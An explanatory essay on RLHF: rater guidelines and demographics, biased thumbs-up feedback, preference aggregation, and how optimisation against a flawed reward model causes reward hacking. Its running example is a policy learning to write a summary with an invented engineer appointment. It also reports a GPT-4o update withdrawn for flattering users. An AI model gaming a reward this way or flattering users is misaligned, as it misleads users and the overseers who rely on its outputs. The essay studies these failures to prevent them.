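Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is written mainly for Claude and describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from it. The document is the final authority on these matters, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the document in training to create synthetic data and to rank responses.

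When an AI model ranks responses by a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, the rankings depend heavily on how the model interprets the document. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), a study of public views on the Model Spec, gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and notes that different readings of this rule would produce different rankings of the same responses.

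Neither document is a manual for human raters. OpenAI leaves its full training methods and some internal policy distinctions out of the Model Spec, so an outsider can't tell how raters should handle a borderline case. The companies that supply raters also write their own rules. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. found Surge AI's safety guidelines for contractors, which covered topics such as medical advice and hate speech. Business Insider found a Surge spreadsheet of websites that raters working on Claude should or shouldn't use, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used*. Raters could use Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine but not the New York Times or Reddit. Anthropic said it wasn't involved in making the list, so even the laboratory may not know everything its raters have been told.

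### What changes with the raters

Replacing some raters with similar people makes little difference. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. But OpenAI had hired all the labelers through the same two companies. Of the 19 who answered a survey about their backgrounds, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

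*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider group, with participants from 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with AI models in late 2023, about two-thirds of them about the participants' values or controversial topics. The models are now obsolete, but the experiment shows how much a ranking can depend on who votes. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

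Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less than when 100 representative Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the population's average rating was slightly higher than with the representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model, when shown alongside three others picked at random, was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

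Later work at Meta produced Community Alignment, a larger and more multilingual dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and with the data Anthropic released in 2022.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Median comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | Unknown |
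| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | 67 |

Anthropic's raters made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's habits could affect a noticeable share of the data. Community Alignment draws on people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about a single prompt.

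Before building the dataset, the Meta team surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among responses written to reflect different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving. The team scored these choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. It then scored 21 models' answers to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression, and only 41% of people had scores in the region that the models occupied. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama response that the survey also offered, so this result doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models' answers.

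The survey also found a problem that recruiting more varied raters can't solve. Developers usually draw several responses independently from a model and ask people to choose. When the team drew four this way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no traditional response or no security-minded one, so people who wanted such an answer had no way to show it. Asking a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, averaged across the models tested. Models fine-tuned towards a given value on these more varied sets beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time, compared with roughly half the time when trained on ordinary sets. An AI judge both chose the preferred responses and marked the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data, but not whether people would like the outcome.

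OpenAI's public-input study tested whether people agreed with the company's existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

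The 80% agreement is encouraging but hard to interpret. Earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how the ranking model applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec's text. OpenAI also chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and didn't ask them to weigh one principle against another. After an internal review, it adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

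Researchers disagree about how much demographic categories explain. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of toxicity labels in which adding raters' demographic attributes didn't improve predictions, and real groups worked no better than randomly shuffled ones. The 2026 study used the same dataset and reached a different conclusion. Either way, balancing a sample by age, gender and ethnicity may not capture the differences that matter. For the housing association, whether a staff member handles legal complaints probably matters more than their age.

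### Thumbs and clicks

Developers can also collect feedback from a deployed model's users. If a service produces ten million replies a day and users rate 1% of them, it gets 100,000 ratings a day at almost no cost. The same number of paid judgements would cost $100,000 at the earlier estimate of $1 per human comparison.

But users choose whether to rate, which can distort the results. Suppose that warm and plain replies each satisfy 80% of users, and that dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 4% of the time for either kind. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time after a warm reply but 1% of the time after a plain one. Then 10,000 warm replies would receive 160 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so 67% of their ratings would be positive. The same number of plain replies would receive 80 of each, or 50% positive. A reward model trained on these ratings would score warm replies higher, although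 both kinds satisfy users equally often. Collecting more ratings would make the estimated difference more precise without removing this bias.

Staff also give thumbs ratings too early, usually before they have handled the case and found out what a summary left out. What users want may also not be good for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted models to seem human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the reward for a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update in 2025 because it flattered users.

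Clicks are harder still to interpret. Someone who sends a second message may be interested, or may not have got an answer the first time. In PRISM, responses that ended with a question, such as an offer to say more, tended to get higher ratings. A developer that also counted longer conversations as success would reward those questions twice. A thumbs-up also rates a single reply rather than comparing two. If one user likes a reply to an easy question and another dislikes a reply to a hard one, we can't tell which reply was better. Asking users to choose between two replies to the same message avoids this, but interrupts them more.

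These signals help predict which answers will bring customers back, so developers have a strong commercial reason to use them. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a business using OpenAI's models might want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want. In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment is useful, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the rewards, and OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial.

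Privacy limits how much of this data developers can use. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used prompts from a test site where a recurring notice told customers that their data could be used for training. It left out data from customers' live products and removed personal details from the training prompts. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for reusing conversations that identify someone. The user's permission may not be enough, because an employee who rates a summary can't consent for the tenant whose letter it describes. If privacy-conscious people opt out more often, the remaining data will underrepresent their preferences.

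### Combining conflicting preferences

Suppose that 60% of staff prefer a terse summary to a medium one and a medium one to a long one, while the other 40% rank the medium one first, the long one second and the terse one last. The terse summary beats each alternative 60% to 40%, so a majority vote would choose it. But if raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model gives the medium summary the highest score. It wins 40% of its comparisons with the terse summary and all of those with the long one, for an average of 70%, while the terse summary averages 60%. If the developer had never shown raters the long summary, the terse one would have scored highest.

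An average reward is therefore a kind of voting rule, and its result depends on which responses the developer includes. It may still be the right rule. In this example it selects a compromise that nobody ranks last, whereas 40% rank the majority's choice last. A single reward also pools everyone's data and produces one policy, which is easier to test. The argument for a single reward is strongest where people broadly agree, and Halpern and colleagues accept that people may agree on safety. Even on values, the Meta survey found that scores clustered around the middle of each scale in every country, so a balanced default could suit many people.

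The best argument for several rewards is that some conflicting preferences have no good compromise. A reply that is half religious and half secular may comfort nobody, and strong optimisation against a single reward leaves little room for both religious and secular replies. Halpern and colleagues also see problems with the usual alternatives. Separate rewards for demographic groups depend on fixed categories and may leave too little data for each group, while a reward for every individual can create echo chambers. They propose a calibrated ensemble of reward functions, which needs no group labels.

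However, an ensemble that reproduces every division of opinion could include views that most people find abhorrent. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the most extreme reward functions with a limited loss of accuracy, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose an ensemble has an average squared error of 0.01, and even the best single reward function disagrees with people 20% of the time. The theorem then guarantees that extreme functions have no more than half the total weight only if "extreme" means disagreeing with people more than 100% of the time, which is impossible. Developers would still have to decide which views to exclude.

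Supporters of social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, argue that developers should choose the voting rule openly. Developers can then pick a rule for its properties, such as whether adding a third option can change the winner between the first two. They can also give more weight to the people a decision affects, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text that disproportionately affects a minority. One method, Jury Learning, predicts how each rater would judge a response, then combines the predictions for a jury whose make-up the developer specifies. For summaries of complaints about wheelchair access, the housing association could reserve half the jury seats for disabled tenants.

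A formal procedure makes these choices visible, but someone still has to make them. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The right approach therefore depends on the decision. If staff disagree only about how long summaries should be, the association can let each person choose a setting. If a summary affects how a tenant is treated, the association shouldn't rely on one staff member's taste and needs a rule it can defend to the tenant.

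### What outsiders cannot check

Much of what the public knows about rater instructions comes from leaks. Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour was acceptable. Its rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children, according to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Willison, 2025). TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found thousands of pages of project material that Scale AI had left in publicly accessible files, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a version of its constitution before Anthropic published the full text.

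Laboratories have understandable reasons for secrecy besides protecting personal data. Rating projects can reveal the weaknesses that a developer is trying to fix. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* reports that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, because labelling companies often see clients' private data and prototypes. Publishing detailed safety rules could also help people get around them. OpenAI says it keeps training details out of the Model Spec because they may change even when the intended behaviour doesn't.

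But secrecy makes faults much harder to trace. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, so an outsider can discover that a model flatters people when it shouldn't, but not whether the guideline favoured flattery, the raters ignored the guideline or the reward model predicted the raters' preferences badly. PRISM, Community Alignment and the data from OpenAI's public-input study are available to researchers, but they don't show which comparisons a company used to train a particular commercial model.

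Developers could disclose more without giving away their products. Once a model is released, they could publish old guidelines, along with the number of raters, their countries and languages, and how often the raters agreed with one another before any filtering. An independent auditor could take a sample of the comparisons under a confidentiality agreement and have new raters judge them again. OpenAI published part of its rater instructions and its labelers' demographics in the InstructGPT paper, so disclosing at least that much is practical.

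## How optimisation turns small reward errors into failures

Even with careful raters and a clear guideline, a reward model will score some responses incorrectly. If the reference policy rarely produces those responses, the errors hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. Optimisation can make the overrated responses common, because it raises the probability of high-scoring responses whether or not their scores are correct.

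### Three summaries and a falling KL weight

Suppose the language model can write only three summaries of the tenant's letter. Summary A covers the boiler, the refund request and the deadline. Summary B leaves out the deadline. Summary C mentions only the boiler and falsely claims that an engineer is booked for Tuesday. Each summary has a true quality between 0 and 1, which measures how well it serves the tenant and the staff. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 if the summary names a definite next step, which only C does.

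| Summary | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B: no deadline | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C: invented appointment | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The numbers are adapted from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), where the two common responses also earn small bonuses.

The reward model's mistake looks minor. C scores only 0.1 more than A, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose C over A only 52.5% of the time. Among pairs of different summaries drawn from the reference policy, 92% consist of A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly.

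To find the optimised policy, we multiply each reference probability by exp(reward / weight) and divide by the total. At a KL weight of 0.1:

A: 0.49 × exp(5.4) = 108.5
B: 0.49 × exp(3.6) = 17.9
C: 0.02 × exp(6.4) = 12.0

Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 78%, 13% and 9%. The expected quality is 0.784 × 0.9 + 0.130 × 0.6 + 0.087 × 0.4 = 0.818. The same calculation at other weights gives:

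| KL weight | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | 2% | 0.462 | 0.755 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 | 3.05 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. Quality peaks at a weight of about 0.09 and drops below its starting value when the weight is just above 0.04.

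Quality rises at first because the policy mostly replaces B with A, which is a better summary. At a weight of 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of A against B by 6, but the odds of C against A by only 2.7. C started out 24.5 times less likely than A, so it is still fairly rare. By 0.05, B has almost disappeared, so there is little left to gain from replacing it. At 0.02, the odds of C against A have grown by a factor of 148, making C six times as likely as A. The reward model's error is no larger than it was at the start, but the policy now mostly writes C, the summary that the reward model scores incorrectly.

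Average quality also falls under best-of-n as n grows, from 0.844 for the best of 4 draws to 0.762 for the best of 16 and 0.466 for the best of 100. A larger batch is more likely to contain a C, and best-of-n always selects a C if there is one.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in 2018.

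The regressional form is the mildest. Suppose a response's score is its true quality X plus random noise Z, where X and Z are independent and normally distributed. Then, for a response chosen for its high score:

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here "gain" means the distance above the average response. If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a summary that scores 3 above average has an expected quality only 2 above average. For example, a sound, complete summary might come top of a batch partly because the reward model happens to overrate its phrasing, so it is not as good as its score suggests.

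This kind of noise can shrink a gain but can't reverse it, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. Noise with any other distribution also can't make the selected responses worse than average, as long as it is independent of quality. A better response is at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold, so the responses above the threshold are at least as good on average as the rest. The collapse in the table can happen only if the error depends on quality, as when a bonus goes only to the worst summary.

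Summary C is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary responses breaks down for the highest-scoring ones. Between A and B, the higher-scoring summary is the better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that superficial features dominate the score for responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The toy example understates this problem, because C would appear in about 4% of comparisons. A response with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in 10,000 comparisons. But if it scored 2 points more than the usual responses, optimising with a KL weight of 0.1 would multiply its probability relative to theirs by about 485 million.

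Causal Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. People who read the whole letter tend to include dates in their summaries, so summaries with dates tend to be better. A policy rewarded for including dates might write "Letter received 3 March; boiler failed 10 February; visits missed 17 and 24 February" and leave out the refund. The dates raise the score without making the summary more complete.

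The adversarial form requires someone who knows how the measure works and has a goal of their own. Suppose a claims company discovers that the reward model gives higher scores to summaries with specific sums of money. The company adds "the landlord owes £2,000, payable immediately" to its clients' letters, and the policy copies the line into its summaries as fact. Ordinary optimisation can produce similar results without an adversary, because a training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

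### How rare a perfectly safe proxy is

The strictest standard for a proxy is that raising it should never lower true quality, whichever policies we compare. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another, and unhackable otherwise. Our example is hackable because the policy at weight 0.02 has a higher proxy reward but lower quality than the policy at weight 0.1.

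They prove that, over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both put every policy in the same order. The tenant's letter shows why. We can draw each policy as a point in a triangle whose corners are "always write A", "always write B" and "always write C", with mixtures of these at the other points. Average quality is a weighted sum of the three probabilities, so policies of equal quality lie on parallel straight lines. Policies of equal proxy reward also lie on parallel lines. Unless the two sets of lines run in the same direction, we can move from any point inside the triangle in a direction that raises the proxy and lowers quality.

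A proxy can rank every response correctly and still be hackable if the gaps between its scores are wrong. Suppose it scores responses A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0. A policy that always writes B has a quality of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.2. A policy that writes A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time has a lower average quality, 0.55, but a higher average proxy reward, 0.3.

Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't make proxy and quality an unhackable pair, because those policies still fill a small region of the triangle, where the same argument applies. The pair can be unhackable on a finite list of policies. For example, proxy and quality rank the reference policy and the policies at weights 1 and 0.1 in the same order, but adding the policy at weight 0.05 makes the pair hackable.

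Skalse and colleagues also proved that every finite list of policies that don't all behave the same has an interesting unhackable pair of rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in that proof. The proof also requires that the policies not all lie on a single line, because two rewards that both vary along a line either agree completely or reverse each other somewhere. The correction is small and leaves the main result intact.

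Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend testing any policy trained on one before deployment. But they stress that a hackable proxy needn't lead to harm. Their definition of hackability counts every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would reach. KL-penalised training on the scores 1, 0.2 and 0 would raise quality at every penalty weight. Gans proves that training helps when the reward equals true quality, and the proof relies only on better responses getting larger multipliers. A proxy that ranks all the responses to each prompt correctly is therefore safe to optimise with a KL penalty, even though it is hackable.

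Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), use the same geometry to explain why quality often rises before it falls. Optimisation starts inside the shape and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true reward fastest, both increase. When the policy reaches a boundary, it has to turn and follow it, and raising the proxy further may then lower quality. In the triangle, that boundary is the edge where B has a probability of zero. Only A and C are left there, so the proxy can rise only by replacing A with C. A KL-penalised policy never quite touches the edge, but its path bends along it. The paper derives a safe stopping point from a limit on the angle between the two rewards, but setting that limit requires some knowledge of the true reward.

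### Features the reward leaves out

A reward often leaves out something people care about because the guideline didn't mention it or the raters didn't look for it. The omission is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it misses some differences between fixed sets of rooms but never ranks two of them in the wrong order. If it counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which are worth twice as much.

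According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a reward that covers only some of the features people value can drive true reward arbitrarily low. The result requires that each feature brings diminishing returns and that each further improvement in one feature takes more away from the others.

Summaries roughly meet both conditions because they have limited space. Suppose a summary has 40 words, with x about the repairs and y about the refund and the deadline, and its quality is √x + √y. The reward counts only the words about repairs. The reference policy spends 10 words on repairs and 30 on the rest, for a quality of 8.6. Optimisation first moves it to an even split, which raises quality to 8.9, and then to 40 words about repairs, which lowers quality to 6.3. Quality can't fall further in this example because the formula limits the harm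 from leaving out the deadline. If that harm were unlimited, quality could fall without limit.

Preferences can also change after training, so a reward that was once complete can become incomplete. Gans shows that strong optimisation makes this harder to fix. At a weight of 0.02, the probability of summary B falls from 49% to about 1 in 57,000. If the association later decided it wanted summaries like B, drawing several responses to choose from would almost certainly not produce one. A team that had kept the reference policy and selected from its outputs could change the selection rule instead.

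### When a KL penalty fails to contain the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

The proof constructs a policy that copies the reference almost all the time but, with a small probability c/t, writes a response that scores above t. This adds at least c/t × t = c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence from the reference is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy makes those responses more likely.

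Suppose c = 10 and a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's responses score above t. With t = 1,000, the optimised policy writes such responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it writes them 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.0024 nats. It gains at least 10 in average reward either way. If the fraction were e^(−t), which isn't heavy-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases. With heavy tails, then, a policy can earn a huge average reward with almost no KL penalty. Its average quality barely changes, because nearly all its responses are ordinary.

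Although this shows that such policies exist, training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is very large, such a system may raise the reward more by making rare, extreme responses even more extreme than by improving ordinary ones.

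Capping the reward removes the problem but can cause other errors. Responses that would otherwise score above the cap all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour an excellent response over a very good one when both would exceed it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both seemed to have light tails. Most of the scores the models gave to tens of thousands of sampled texts looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Writing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and measured the scores, not their errors.

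When the error is light-tailed and also independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation works. Quality rises without limit as the KL weight falls, provided that quality itself has light tails and no ceiling. The reason is easy to see for errors that are bounded or normally distributed. Each response's multiplier splits into two factors:

exp((quality + error) / weight) = exp(quality / weight) × exp(error / weight)

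If the error has the same distribution at every level of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level, so it cancels out when we divide by the total. The mix of good and bad responses then changes exactly as it would under a perfect reward. The noise only increases the KL divergence needed to produce that change.

But in experiments, quality does fall under strong optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They think the most likely explanation is that real errors aren't independent of quality. The three summaries fit this explanation, because the worst one gets the entire bonus. Heavy tails can't be the cause there, since the proxy rewards all lie between 0.36 and 0.64.

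Optimisation can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact, except that responses within one standard deviation of the average get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Among responses that score above 5, those near the average with large positive errors outnumber the excellent ones by about 19,000 to 1. Kwa and colleagues give the final gain in quality as zero, which looks like a slip. Selection also favours the best of the near-average responses, so the gain should level off at one standard deviation. But if only responses between one and two standard deviations below average get these random errors, strong selection picks responses one standard deviation worse than average.

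### When a correlated proxy guarantees improvement

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more useful standard than unhackability. It requires only that the proxy correlates positively with true reward on the reference policy's outputs. It calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars helped to manage traffic, and the proxy was average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the drivers stuck behind those cars waited indefinitely.

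If r is the correlation, their theorem gives a minimum for the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured on the reference policy's outputs. χ² is the chi-squared divergence. We calculate it by dividing each response's new probability by its reference probability, averaging this ratio over the new policy's responses and subtracting 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a policy starts to favour rare responses.

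The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to true quality and an error that is uncorrelated with quality under the reference policy. The new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation. If the proxy has risen by more than this, some of the rise must come from true quality.

For the three summaries, the correlation is 0.82. At a weight of 0.1, the proxy gain is 0.77 standard deviations and χ² is 0.67, so the true gain must be at least (0.77 − 0.47) / 0.82 = 0.37 standard deviations, or 0.058.

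| KL weight | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.1 | at least +0.058 | +0.075 |
| 0.05 | at least +0.035 | +0.037 |
| 0.02 | no gain guaranteed | −0.272 |

For a single prompt, gentle optimisation improves quality if the proxy has any positive correlation with it. At a large KL weight, the change in quality is approximately the covariance of quality and proxy divided by the weight. The covariance here is 0.0119, so the predicted gain at weight 1 is 0.0119. The actual gain is 0.0117. But the correlation has to hold among responses to the same prompt. A reward model might give high scores to all summaries of easy letters and low scores to all summaries of hard ones. Its scores would then correlate with quality overall, but this wouldn't help training improve the summaries, because training can't change which letters arrive.

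The correlation is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on responses that may be missing from the sample. If someone checks 100 of the reference policy's summaries, there is a 13% chance that none of them is a C. With only A and B in the sample, the correlation is exactly 1, and the formula would predict that every rise in the proxy comes with a rise in quality. The worst overrated responses from real language models may be far rarer than C's 2%, so a sample of ordinary size would usually miss them. The correlation also depends on how often the reference policy writes each summary, and would be −0.24 if all three were equally common.

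Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. In their language-model test, the reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the test is stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL. The "true" reward also came from a larger reward model, which the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit too.

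For agents that act over many steps, they argue that the penalty should apply to the situations the agent reaches as well as to each action. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving slightly less insulin at each step led to very different glucose levels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of hacking and proves that its corrected proxies aren't hackable under that definition.

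### Which errors the guarantees cover

The pessimistic and positive theorems are compatible because they assume different things about where the error lies and how far the policy can move. In the pessimistic results, Skalse and colleagues allow every policy and almost any error, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let optimisation continue without limit against a reward with a known gap. In the positive results, Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of quality, while Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to depend on quality but limit how far the policy moves. In each case, the outcome depends on whether a high score still indicates quality among the responses that optimisation makes more common.

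"True reward" in these theorems can mean either what people want or only what the raters would say. The pessimistic results apply under both meanings, and omitted features are often a label error, meaning that the raters' labels don't reflect what people want. The positive results could also cover both label error and fitting error, which is the reward model's mismatch with the labels, but only if someone checked the results' assumptions against what people want. Teams usually have only the raters' labels to check against, so the guarantee then covers only fitting error.

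Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a reward model that generalises well to the reference policy's outputs will correlate with true reward, but this argument also fails if most raters make the same mistake.

Suppose the raters never open the tenant's letter and believe the Tuesday appointment in summary C is real. Their judgement then matches the proxy reward exactly, including the bonus. The fitting error is zero and the correlation between the proxy and the raters' judgement is 1, so Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the raters' average score will rise as much as the proxy does. At a weight of 0.02, that score rises from 0.454 to 0.626, while true quality falls from 0.743 to 0.471. A stronger KL penalty would limit the damage by keeping C rare, but the team could not tell from the raters' scores that it needed one. Someone would have to compare the summaries with the letter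 or notice that no engineer came on Tuesday.

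## Testing a reward model before optimising against it

An ordinary accuracy test can miss the rare errors that ruin a policy, so a team should test a reward model in several ways before optimising against it. The easiest tests reuse comparisons the team already has, while the most laborious require people to judge responses that the reward model picked. Most of these tests rely on the same kind of label as training, so they can't expose label error.

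### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The usual first test measures how often the reward model correctly predicts comparisons held back from training. The team should hold back whole letters rather than single pairs, because pairs about the same letter share much of their text. With 1,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about plus or minus three points, so a gap of one or two points between reward models could be due to chance.

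It also helps to score a crude baseline. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark and used it to test a baseline that scores responses only by length. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the baseline picked the correct one 46% of the time, and only 31% of the time on code. A length baseline can do much better at predicting preference labels. If always choosing the longer summary predicts 64% of the housing association's labels and the reward model predicts 68%, the reward model may have learned little beyond favouring longer summaries.

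Average accuracy can also hide low accuracy in one category. Suppose the reward model is right on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs about letters with a late deadline, which make up 5% of the total. Its overall accuracy is still 73%. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the quality of the trained policy slightly better than average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any weak category.

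### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Held-out pairs usually come from the same models as the training pairs, but during optimisation the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained five reward models for one policy, a fine-tuned version of the open model Pythia-2.8B, and varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward that stood in for human raters.

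The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly on new prompts, but only 59% of pairs that the policy had written. The one trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A benchmark of other models' answers would therefore have favoured the first reward model, although the second was better at ranking this policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's outputs worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

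The housing association could draw two summaries from its current policy for each of 300 new letters and have people compare them. At $1 per comparison, this costs $300 and measures the reward model's accuracy to within about five percentage points. The result applies only to the policy at the start of training, so the team should repeat the test as the outputs change.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

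Accuracy measures whether the better response scores higher, but not by how much. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of that gap. Suppose a policy writes summaries A, B and C each a third of the time and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score them as follows.

| Summary | True quality | Flat model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| B: no deadline | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
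| C: boiler only | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat model ranks all six pairs correctly. The steep model wrongly puts C above B, so it gets five out of six. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, each step changes a response's logit (the number that the network converts into a probability) by

step size × probability × (score − average score)

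With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, the first step raises A's logit by 0.007 under the flat model and by 0.156 under the steep one. After ten steps, the flat model has raised A's share from 33% to 36% and average quality from 0.600 to 0.613. The steep model has raised them to 83% and 0.818, despite its mistake about B and C. The flat model would need more than 200 steps to reach those levels.

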